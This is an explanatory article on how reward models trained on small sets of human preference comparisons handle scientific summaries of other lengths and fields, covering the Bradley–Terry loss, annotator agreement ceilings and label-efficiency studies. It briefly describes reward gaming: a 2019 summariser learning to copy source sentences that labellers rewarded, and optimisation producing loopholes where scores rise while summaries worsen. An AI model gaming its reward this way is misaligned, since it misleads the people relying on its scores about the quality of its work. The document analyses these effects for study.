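# Do reward models trained on few human preferences generalise to scientific summaries of other lengths and fields?

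## Reward models, preference data and scientific summaries

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a text and returns a single number, its score. Developers train it on choices people made between pairs of texts, aiming to give the higher score to the text a person would prefer. They then use the score in place of a person's judgement. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe the main uses: selecting training examples, ranking several outputs of a language model to keep the best, and training a language model to write texts that score higher. These uses can involve scoring far more text than the original judges could read.

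A summary of a genetics paper can read well and still be wrong, and often only a geneticist would notice. Geneticists' time is expensive, so it would help a great deal if a reward model could learn from a few hundred of their choices between summaries to rank new ones as they would. But the new summaries may be longer than the ones the geneticists compared, or come from another field, such as immunology, and Zhong and colleagues note that reward models often perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data.

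### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a source text, two candidate summaries of it, and a person's choice between them. Developers usually start with an existing language model and add one small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design. The reward model takes the source and one summary together as input, so the number scores the summary in relation to that source.

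The judges never supply the numbers themselves. They only choose between texts, so the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge picks A over B with probability

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so the developer writes each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score r, that is, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

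P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead.

Suppose summary A scores 1.2 and summary B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. The training loss for this comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the person chose B, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which is equivalent to searching for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

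Two features of this loss matter for generalisation. First, it depends only on the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as any other pair with that difference. Since both summaries in a comparison share a source, the loss puts no direct constraint on how a summary of one paper should score against a summary of another. Second, the loss uses the judges' choices but not their reasons. If the summary they chose was usually both more accurate and longer, a model that scores accuracy and a model that scores length will fit the data about equally well. Comparisons in which the shorter summary is more accurate would distinguish the two models, but a small training set may contain very few.

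### The Reddit study of 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained an early reward model for summaries and documented it unusually well in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, are long out of date, but the team released its comparisons and described in detail how it collected them.

Their sources were posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They kept 123,169 of about 3 million posts. They dropped forums that a general reader could not follow and posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also dropped posts whose own summary, the "reference summary", was shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, to limit the influence of length on judgements of quality. About two thirds of the remaining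 posts are about relationships.

OpenAI reports using about 80 contractors as labellers, paid by the hour rather than by the summary. They received paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and the researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The instructions ranked capturing the essence of the post first, then clarity and accuracy, with brevity and style near the bottom. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Most comparisons went to a single labeller. Of the 21 labellers who answered an optional survey, one had a doctorate, and that lack of specialist training would matter much more for posts about chromosomes than for posts about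 dating.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Some of the summaries were the Reddit users' own. The rest came from successive versions of the researchers' models, including some already trained against earlier reward models. The researchers say they chose these without a systematic plan.

Relative to that figure, a small set has between a few hundred and a few thousand comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used no set that small. Their first reward model used about 10,800 comparisons, and their test of how data size affects accuracy started at 8,000. An earlier project they cite, by Böhm and colleagues, was in the small range and learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. Small sets are almost unavoidable when scientific experts make the comparisons. If a geneticist needed five minutes for each one, 1,000 comparisons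 would take about 83 hours, and a set as large as the Reddit one would take about 5,400 hours.

### What a scientific summary is for

A good summary of Riquet and colleagues' 1999 paper on the genetics of milk production in dairy cattle depends on who wants it. The researchers had already traced an effect on milk production to chromosome 14. To locate it more precisely, they examined the DNA of seven bulls at a dense set of markers and looked for a stretch that the bulls might have inherited from a common ancestor. The results further supported one interval on the chromosome.

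The shortest kind is the one-sentence summary, which gives a researcher scanning a list of papers one reason to open a paper or skip it. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 such summaries, averaging 25 words, from reviews whose authors had annotated their own reference lists. They use the cattle paper as an example, which Andersson's review describes as showing how to use shared descent and extensive pedigrees to map traits finely in farm animals. Andersson didn't mention milk or chromosome 14, presumably because readers of his review would want the paper for its method. Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020) made the one-sentence summary a task for language models in *TLDR*, and they stress that writing one takes expert background knowledge.

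An abstract helps a researcher decide whether to read the paper in full or rely on its findings, so it needs to give the question, method and result in enough detail to judge them. The abstracts in Lyu and Ke's collection average 192 words, and most journals published by PLOS set a limit of 300, according to *On the Composition of Scientific Abstracts* (2016). *Machine Learning Information Retrieval and Summarisation to Support Systematic Review* (2024) notes that, since every paper already has an abstract, automatic summaries of single papers tend to be either shorter or richer than the abstract.

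Plain-language summaries are for people outside the field, who first need to know why the researchers asked the question. *Making Science Simple* (Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares abstracts with plain-language summaries from PLOS, where authors write their own (176 words on average), and from the journal eLife, where expert editors write them (348 words). In eLife, background takes up 55% of the sentences in the plain-language summaries and 41% in the abstracts, while results take up 18% and 31%. A plain-language summary of the cattle paper, for example, would have to explain what a genetic marker is but could leave out the seven bulls.

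Readers of a related-work section want to know how earlier research bears on the new study. For example, a team working on milk would cite Riquet and colleagues for chromosome 14, while a team working on pigs would cite them for the method. Lyu and Ke object to treating such passages as general summaries because the citing author picks out whatever serves the citing paper. The paragraphs in one collection they describe average about 120 words.

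People who read a synthesis of many papers, such as doctors or, in this case, a cattle breeder, have a decision to make and need to know what the studies together support and where they conflict. A sentence could describe the cattle paper accurately and still mislead the breeder if studies of other herds had found no such effect, and nobody could detect that from the cattle paper alone. The abstracts of medical systematic reviews counted by Goldsack and colleagues average 576 words.

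There is no single standard of quality for a reward model to capture. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) objects that developers mostly optimise existing reward models for general benchmarks with fixed criteria, although each scientific writing task has its own requirements.

### Four changes that can break a reward model

Suppose developers train a reward model on immunologists' comparisons of one-sentence summaries, all written by one language model from immunology papers. Someone then uses the reward model to score summaries of the cattle paper.

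A reward model trained on comparisons of immunology summaries may miss errors in another field, such as genetics. Suppose one candidate summary states that the researchers found the gene for milk yield, and another that they narrowed down a region that affects milk production. Only the second is right, but the first is crisper, and the model may not have learned the difference between a region and a gene from the immunology comparisons. Existing datasets also cover fields unevenly. In CiteSum, a large set of citation sentences that Lyu and Ke discuss, 80% of the papers are in computer science and about 2% in medicine. The type of source can change along with the field. Reddit posts in the 2020 study had at most 512 tokens, whereas *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) notes that some eLife articles exceed 35,000. A reward model that receives only the abstract cannot check a claim that depends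 on the rest of the article.

A change in summary length causes a different problem. In 25 words, the writer mainly has to choose what to keep, and Andersson kept the method. A 190-word summary has room for the method, the bulls and the chromosome, and errors in the details begin to matter. A reward model trained only on single sentences has had little chance to learn how experts weigh such errors. The two summaries in a pair may also differ more in length. An extra sentence slows down someone scanning a reference list but helps someone who wants to reuse the marker map, so a weight on length that suited the training comparisons may have the wrong sign for longer summaries.

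Summaries also vary with who or what writes them. Lyu and Ke had five openly available language models summarise 35,621 abstracts and told them how many words the human summary had. Even so, gpt-oss averaged 62 words, while the human summaries averaged 25. On all seven readability formulas, every model's summaries were harder to read than the human ones and, except for Llama 4 on one formula, harder than the abstracts too. The models also reused more of the abstract's wording than the human summaries did. If a reward model's training pairs contained few summaries full of phrases from the abstract, it might score such a summary of the cattle paper as though the copying showed care. Training a language model to maximise the reward also produces a new writing model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how such training can lead to styles, lengths and loopholes that were rare in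 the comparisons, and how, if taken far enough, it can make the summaries worse while their scores keep rising.

Finally, the judges may change. A geneticist and a cattle breeder could read the same two summaries of the same paper and choose differently, both with good reason. Unlike a change of field, length or writing model, a change of judges alters the right answer for the same texts, and no single ranking can satisfy two groups that want opposite things. The Bradley–Terry probability does not show whether judges are divided in this way. A value of 0.69 fits both a panel of geneticists who all waver a little and a mixed panel in which 69% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a small demonstration on synthetic data, in which models that predicted familiar judges well from their choices alone did markedly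 worse on a new type of judge. The judges were mathematical constructions and the study used no summaries, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect would be among scientists.

### What pairwise accuracy measures

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons (those set aside from training) in which the model gives the higher score to the summary the person preferred. Guessing yields 50%. Since people often disagree about which summary is better, even an ideal reward model would fall short of 100%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the score gap, so 1.2 against 0.4 counts the same as 0.5 against 0.4. For example, on research ideas rather than summaries, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports 69% for a reward model that predicts which of two biology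 ideas a scientist would rate as more novel.

The meaning of a reward model's accuracy depends on which comparisons are held out. These are usually a random portion of the same collection. In the Reddit study, that would mean posts from the same forums, summaries of similar length from the same group of models, and choices by the same contractors. High accuracy on them is therefore no evidence of how well the reward model would handle text from other sources, summaries of other lengths or from other models, or choices by other people.

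Even within the collection, average accuracy can hide large differences between fields. If nine tenths of the held-out pairs concern immunology and one tenth genetics, an accuracy of 75% is compatible with 78% on immunology and pure guessing on genetics. Small collections also add sampling error, so a measured 75% on 100 held-out pairs has a margin of roughly eight points either way. Testing how a change of length affects the immunologists' reward model would require the same immunologists to compare longer summaries, written by the same language model about similar papers.

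## How often annotators and experts agree

Whether 70% is a good accuracy for a reward model depends on how often people agree about the comparisons and on who those people are. A reward model can closely match a group of annotators and still miss what a specialist would notice.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators make the same choice. Suppose two geneticists judge the same 100 pairs of summaries, with these results:

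| | Second picks A | Second picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| First picks B | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, a rate of 0.75. But they would often agree even if neither had read anything. If the first picked A at random 55% of the time and the second 60% of the time, both would pick A on 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the pairs and both would pick B on 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, so luck alone would give 0.51. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got:

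kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one option nearly always wins. Suppose A is always the summary from the stronger of two models, and the geneticists both pick A on 70 pairs, both pick B on 5 and disagree on the other 25 (10 one way, 15 the other). Their agreement rate is still 0.75, but chance agreement is now 0.71 and kappa is only 0.14.

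Researchers can avoid this problem by shuffling which summary appears as A. Chance agreement on a two-way choice is then close to 0.5, and kappa is about 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so kappa adds no information beyond that rate. It is still useful for comparing studies that offered different numbers of options, because people who choose among four summaries agree by chance only a quarter of the time.

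### The agreement ceiling

If two annotators agree at rate a and each test label comes from one annotator, the highest accuracy a perfect reward model could reach is not simply a, as a short derivation shows.

Assume that the annotators are independent, so neither sees the other's choice, and exchangeable, so they are equally careful and have the same tastes. For each comparison, let q be the probability that an annotator picks the more popular summary, so q is between 0.5 and 1. Two annotators pick the same summary with probability q² + (1 − q)². The best scorer always gives the more popular summary the higher score, so it matches a single annotator with probability q.

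The algebra is easier with d = 2q − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a unanimous choice. The probability of agreement becomes (1 + d²)/2 and the best accuracy (1 + d)/2. Averaging over all the comparisons gives

a = (1 + mean of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + mean of d) / 2

The first line fixes the mean of d² at 2a − 1. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² never exceeds d, so the mean of d is at least 2a − 1 and the ceiling is at least a. In the other direction, the mean of d cannot exceed the square root of the mean of d², because a variance cannot be negative. Together,

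a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The same agreement rate between annotators can correspond to different limits on how accurately a scorer can predict their choices. If annotators are unanimous on 64% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 36%, two of them agree at a rate of 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. No scorer can predict the random choices, so its accuracy is also limited to 0.82. If annotators instead split nine to one on every comparison, their agreement rate is still 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, but a scorer that always picks the majority's choice is right 90% of the time.

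Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about summaries of news articles 66.9% of the time. The formula gives a ceiling somewhere between 67% and 79% for those comparisons. A reward model with 67% accuracy would match the human agreement rate, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 12 points below its ceiling.

The Reddit data give some idea of which is more likely. On pairs of summaries from one of the team's smaller models, two labellers agreed 68.6% of the time, and the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters matched a labeller 70.8% of the time. The majority choice of several other labellers matched a labeller 74.4% of the time, so a scorer could evidently do better than the reward model. If all disagreement came from coin flips, polling more labellers would not raise agreement, because the majority of several coin flips is another coin flip. If every comparison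 were equally noisy, a majority of three should match a further labeller 74.4% of the time, exactly as observed. The data don't justify so close a match, because the standard errors are about two points and some majorities included more than three people, but the result does point towards the upper end of the range (about 80% for these pairs). For news articles, the majority matched a labeller 74.5% of the time, but the standard error was nearly seven points, so that result is consistent with almost any value in the range.

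### Contractors and researchers at OpenAI

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on a subset of comparisons with many researcher labels, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent. The standard errors are two and four points respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

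Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs contained two summaries sampled from the same trained model, while the easiest contained one summary from a model and one written by the Reddit user.

In one hard case, seven labellers compared two summaries about a woman who grew up without her mother and dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. The first summary covered the range of her worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. A scorer that picked the majority's choice would agree with a randomly chosen labeller 57% of the time.

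Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other. One of them may have missed something in the post, though people who discuss a decision can also simply persuade each other. Without any discussion, the majority choice of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators agree for good reasons, which was a problem in an earlier OpenAI project. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers from Scale AI to pick the best of four summaries, and trained a language model on 60,000 of these choices. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labellers preferred the model's summaries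 to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of articles. They also preferred the source's first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. They suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copied text, which takes much less time than checking every claim. This shortcut was a reasonable test of accuracy. The researchers judged the copying model's summaries accurate for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But a copied sentence can be true and still be a poor choice. Three sentences copied from the abstract of the cattle paper would pass the labellers' check even if they left out the method that made the paper worth citing.

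Comparing the two projects requires adjusting for the number of options. The table does this by giving the kappa that each rate implies, assuming chance agreement is 25% for a choice among four and 50% for a choice between two.

| Who agreed with whom, on Reddit posts | 2019, best of four | Kappa | 2020, better of two | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers with each other | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
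| Labellers with researchers | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The comparison is rough, since the two projects used different models and different mixes of pairs. Still, the researchers' agreement with each other barely differs between the projects, which suggests that the task was about as difficult in both. The large change is in how well the labellers matched the researchers, and by 2020 the team was training labellers and giving them regular feedback. In 2019 the labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect if many of them shared a shortcut, although the gap of eight points is not large next to a standard error of five. (The 2019 paper is also inconsistent here. Its main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and labellers, but the appendix table with all three pairings gives 38%.)

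A reward model trained on the 2019 labels could have scored well on held-out comparisons from the same labellers, because their preference for copied text is easy to predict. The better figures for 2020 only show that contractors can learn to judge summaries of dating posts as a group of AI researchers would. For scientific summaries, the more useful figure would be how often scientists agree.

### Researchers voting on answers from the literature

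The largest set of such judgements here comes from SciArena, a public website that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built to compare language models. A researcher asks a question, for example about the current challenges in characterising large RNA molecules. A retrieval system searches a database of scientific papers and passes the top 30 abstracts and excerpts to two randomly chosen language models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and another model removes bold type, bullet points and similar formatting that might sway the reader. The researcher then votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both bad".

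These answers differ somewhat from scientific summaries because each condenses many papers in response to one question, and voters can judge whether it helps them without opening the papers it cites. But the voters are working scientists. Zhao and colleagues recruited 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences for the initial phase. Each had written at least two peer-reviewed publications, had used AI tools for literature work, and took an hour of training.

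To check the votes, the team drew 100 questions with their answer pairs from each discipline and gave them to a second expert. They also had annotators judge pairs again at least two weeks after their first vote. The table's last column shows the result of applying the ceiling formula to the agreement rates.

| Discipline | Agreement | Kappa | Self-consistency | Kappa | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
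| Natural science | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Healthcare | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.78–0.87 |
| Engineering | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.90 |

The ceilings are approximate because the formula assumes two options, and about 11% of the site's 20,832 votes are ties or "both bad". The extra options also affect kappa. With the site's overall mix of votes, chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.40, so an agreement rate of 0.82 would give an ordinary kappa of 0.70. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, but theirs is weighted, so a near miss (such as a tie against a win) counts as less than a full disagreement.

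The agreement rate of 0.82 is between two experts with closely related research backgrounds. A cattle geneticist and an immunologist would probably agree less often, although both are natural scientists.

Researchers agreed with their own earlier votes far more often than with each other. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect stable differences in what researchers want from an answer, since carelessness or indecision would make one person's votes vary about as much as two people's votes differ. Some researchers may have remembered their first vote, however. These differences break the assumption that annotators are exchangeable. A reward model that predicts a randomly chosen researcher's votes has an accuracy ceiling of 0.82 to 0.90. The ceiling rises to 0.94 to 0.97 for a model that only has to predict one particular researcher, based on the same formula applied to self-consistency.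 A developer who collects all 500 comparisons from one geneticist may therefore see higher accuracy than one who collects them from ten, without having learned anything more about good summaries.

A test of transfer to a new field needs its own measurement of agreement, because measured agreement differs between disciplines. If a reward model scored 80% on healthcare and 74% on the humanities, part of the drop could come from humanities researchers agreeing less with each other, which limits the score a model can reach. With 100 pairs per discipline, each agreement rate has a margin of seven or eight points, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.78 could be partly chance.

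SciArena later opened to the wider research community, and three of its authors reviewed 150 of the new votes. They could not judge 17 because the content was unfamiliar. Of the remaining 133, they called 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible and 12 wrong. This is weaker evidence than a second independent vote, because people who see a vote and then judge whether it is reasonable will tend to find that it is.

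### Near-experts and deep experts

Annotators may need more than a doctorate in the right discipline. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) varied how well the same five freelance annotators knew the topics of long reports, which AI systems had compiled from the literature to answer computer science questions. Four of the annotators had a doctorate and one had a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and the other was a mathematician with experience of annotating computer science.

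In the main part of the study, annotators read three reports on a randomly assigned question and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 questions yielded 600 pairs of reports, and two annotators judged each pair. They agreed on 55.0% of pairs, which looks low next to SciArena's 82%.

Much of the difference comes from how Hwang and colleagues counted ties. They counted it as a disagreement when one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half-credit for such cases, but that can't be right as stated, because half-credit on every remaining pair would only raise 55.0% to 77.5%. They presumably used a more generous rule. The 55.0% figure shouldn't go into the ceiling formula, because the formula doesn't allow for ties.

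Agreement depends on how much the compared systems differ in quality, as well as on who judges them. The 55.0% covers reports from six systems, several of them about equally good. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the best and worst systems, agreement rose to 73.1%. With the two best, it was 55.3%. The Reddit comparisons showed the same pattern. If developers use a reward model to improve a summariser and its summaries become more alike in quality, the agreement ceiling will fall even if the judges and the field stay the same.

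The two smaller parts of the study concern expertise. In the near-expert setting, the four computer scientists each picked five existing questions within or near their own area, which gave 60 pairs. In the deep-expert setting, all five annotators each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, which gave 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues compared the annotators' rankings with the scores of an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the reports. The judge agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of pairs and with deep experts on 57.3%. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.50 for near-experts and 0.25 for deep experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such a judge can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for someone who knows the topic in depth.

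That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap of 7.7 points is between samples of 60 and 75 pairs, and its standard error is about eight points even before accounting for the pairs coming in threes from the same question. The questions also differed between the settings, and one of the six systems had to be replaced. The pattern also differed between tasks. The judge agreed more with deep experts than with near-experts when annotators flagged irrelevant passages (54.7% of pairs against 43.3%), but less when they checked whether citations fully supported the claims (53.3% against 63.3%). Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature have firmer views about how much support a claim needs.

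In a follow-up, the researchers took the ten questions in each setting on which annotators and the model judge disagreed most. They showed the annotators 151 passages whose relevance was in dispute, with the judge's reasoning where available. Annotators could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. In both settings, they kept their own only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This contrast between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the 151 decisions as independent, although only a handful of people made them.

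To save time, a developer collecting a small set of expert comparisons might show each geneticist a language model's verdict before they choose. Geneticists working outside their specialty may adopt that verdict, and their labels will then look like expert judgements while partly repeating the model's. Agreement between annotators would probably rise too, because they would all be relying on the same source.

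### Overall preference and separate criteria

In both smaller settings, the annotators also rated each report on the criteria the LLM judge used. They flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated on a five-point scale whether the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. They then ranked the three reports overall. The whole procedure took about 90 minutes per question, roughly twice as long as ranking alone.

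The extra time produced information that the rankings did not contain. The judge's coverage scores matched the near-experts' overall rankings on only 25.0% of pairs, but matched the same annotators' coverage ratings on 58.3%. For deep experts, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. The judge was passable at assessing coverage, but the rankings alone would have hidden this because coverage had little to do with which report people liked best.

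Hwang and colleagues found a similar effect for citations when they controlled which claims people checked. Annotators had originally picked their own claims, which often differed from the ones the judge examined. So the team gave 15 researchers in AI and language processing a set of 80 claims that the judge had already assessed. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation did. The judge was usually more lenient than they were.

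The annotators also weighed the criteria differently. One annotator's overall rankings correlated mainly with their own ratings of relevance and coverage, and another's with relevance and how well citations supported the claims. This fits the SciArena result that researchers are consistent with themselves but less so with each other. Two deep experts might agree that a summary of the cattle paper is accurate but omits the number of bulls, and still choose differently because only one considers that number important.

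A reward model trained on overall choices learns a single weighting of these criteria. With a few hundred comparisons from several experts, that weighting may depend heavily on which expert judged the most pairs. If the experts also rated each criterion, the developer could at least see what they disagreed about, but each comparison would take twice as long, so the same budget would buy half as many.

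Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preference mainly to compare whole systems. The judge's average scores ranked the six systems somewhat as the annotators did (tau 0.40), but agreement on individual reports was weaker (tau 0.25). On pairs where both annotators agreed, the figures rose to 0.60 and 0.36. Averaging over many reports hides mistakes on individual ones. A reward model has to rank two summaries of the same paper, so the figures for individual reports are the relevant ones.

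### Crowds, specialists and whom to ask

Specialists are expensive, which is a reason to use crowd workers instead. SummEval (Fabbri et al., 2021) collected ratings of the same news summaries from crowd workers and from experts. Its experts knew about summarisation, which is a different skill from knowing the subject of the text. Someone who is very good at spotting an incoherent summary may not know that "gene" should have been "region".

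Researchers and general users seem to judge citations differently. Zhao and colleagues had a language model classify whether each citation in SciArena's answers supported the text, then estimated how both kinds of citation affected researchers' votes. They used an extended Bradley–Terry model, in which a positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tend to win. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradictory ones. They compare these with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 from Search Arena, a similar site for general users of AI search tools, who apparently rewarded citations whether or not they supported the text. The two sites also differ in their questions and models, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. But a reward model trained on the general users' votes would probably favour answers padded with irrelevant citations,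 which researchers mark down.

If some annotators know a topic much better than others, then a developer with a small budget should care about who judges which pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied this with simulated annotators. They added a factor β to the Bradley–Terry formula to represent how reliably an annotator can judge a particular pair:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

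Setting β to 1 gives the original formula. With a score difference of 0.8, raising β from 1 to 3 increases the annotator's chance of picking the better option from 69% to 92%. At β = 0, the annotator is guessing. Each simulated annotator had a high β in one area and a low β elsewhere, and some comparisons fell outside every annotator's area.

The researchers trained programs on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk, with feedback from four such annotators. Sending each comparison to the annotator with the highest β, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the pole task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task. Each average comes from five runs. The gain is much less certain on the pole task, where rewards varied widely between runs (standard deviations above 330).

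The simulation involved no text or people, and it made the problem easier in two ways. First, it used every annotator's true β, whereas Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that real expertise isn't directly visible. A developer would have to infer it from publication records or from how consistently someone judges similar pairs. Second, the simulated annotators all had the same preferences and differed only in how reliably their choices reflected them. With real scientists, sending every cattle paper to the panel's only cattle geneticist would probably reduce careless errors, but it would also make that person's tastes the standard for the whole field.

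## Training experiments with few or filtered comparisons

Even if the right geneticist judges every pair, a few hundred comparisons may be too few to train on. Researchers have tried to get more out of small sets, for example by training further on unlabelled texts or choosing comparisons more carefully. They mostly test the resulting models on comparisons from the same collection as the training data. This measures label efficiency, which is how few human choices a reward model needs to predict more choices of the same kind. A very label-efficient model can still fail on longer summaries or in another field.

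### The data curve in the Reddit study

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same Reddit collection by about 1.1 points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, or three doublings, added only about 3.3 points. Increasing the model size by a little over six doublings added about 11 points. At these rates, doubling the model size helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. This is encouraging for a developer with little money to pay geneticists, since switching to a larger language model is usually cheaper than collecting three times as many expert judgements.

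The trend probably underestimates how much accuracy falls below 8,000 comparisons, where the study had no data. At the measured rate, the four halvings from 8,000 comparisons to 500 would lower accuracy by only 4.4 points. But a reward model with no training is at 50%. If it reaches 67% with 8,000 comparisons and learns almost nothing from the first 50, it has to gain 17 points in the seven or so doublings between 50 and 8,000. That is about 2.3 points per doubling, twice the measured rate. At 500 comparisons, its accuracy would be about 58%, while the trend predicts 63%. The Reddit reward models also began as models that the team had already trained to summarise Reddit posts, an advantage that a developer in genetics might lack.

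A later experiment on the same Reddit data suggests that the drop can be much larger. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary reward model scored 56.5% when trained on 5,000 of the comparisons and 77.8% when trained on all 92,000 in the paper's version of the data. That gap is 21 points, while the slope from 2020 would predict less than five. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and the model trained on 5,000 comparisons may have had too little training as well as too little data. If it had the same settings as the study's other baselines (one pass through the data in batches of 256), it received only about 20 parameter updates.

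### Learning from unlabelled pairs

GRAM is itself a way to reduce the number of labels needed. Unlike a standard reward model, it reads the source and both candidate texts together and predicts the letter A or B to indicate which is better. To score a single text, the developer has a language model write a second one as a reference. The score is the probability GRAM assigns to the original text being better than the reference, averaged over both orders of presentation.

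Training has two stages. In the first, a language model learns to write two different responses to each input, without any information about which is better. This is meant to teach it how responses to the same input can differ. In the second, it learns from human choices.

Wang and colleagues trained versions of GRAM on different texts in the first stage, using 100,000 unlabelled pairs for each version. The second stage was the same for all versions and used 5,000 labelled Reddit comparisons.

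| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary reward model) | 56.5% |
| General responses, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General responses, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries from the Reddit comparisons | 74.7% |

The test comparisons came from the same Reddit collection as the labels, and so did the unlabelled pairs for the best version. Matching the unlabelled texts to the task raised the score by 7.3 points, from 67.4% to 74.7%. This could be useful in science, because a language model can write two summaries for each of 100,000 genetics abstracts without a geneticist reading any of them. However, the experiment did not directly test whether such pairs would help a reward model with labels from immunologists judge genetics summaries, since every version was tested in the same field as its labels.

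The study reports that GRAM scored 75.6% when trained on 3,000 labelled summary comparisons, close to the 77.8% it scored with 92,000. But that version of GRAM had already been trained on a general set of up to 400,000 labelled comparisons. The general set probably included summaries, because the researchers had to filter them out for the experiment in the table. The 3,000 labels were therefore only those used in the last step, and the model may have already seen many other human choices between summaries.

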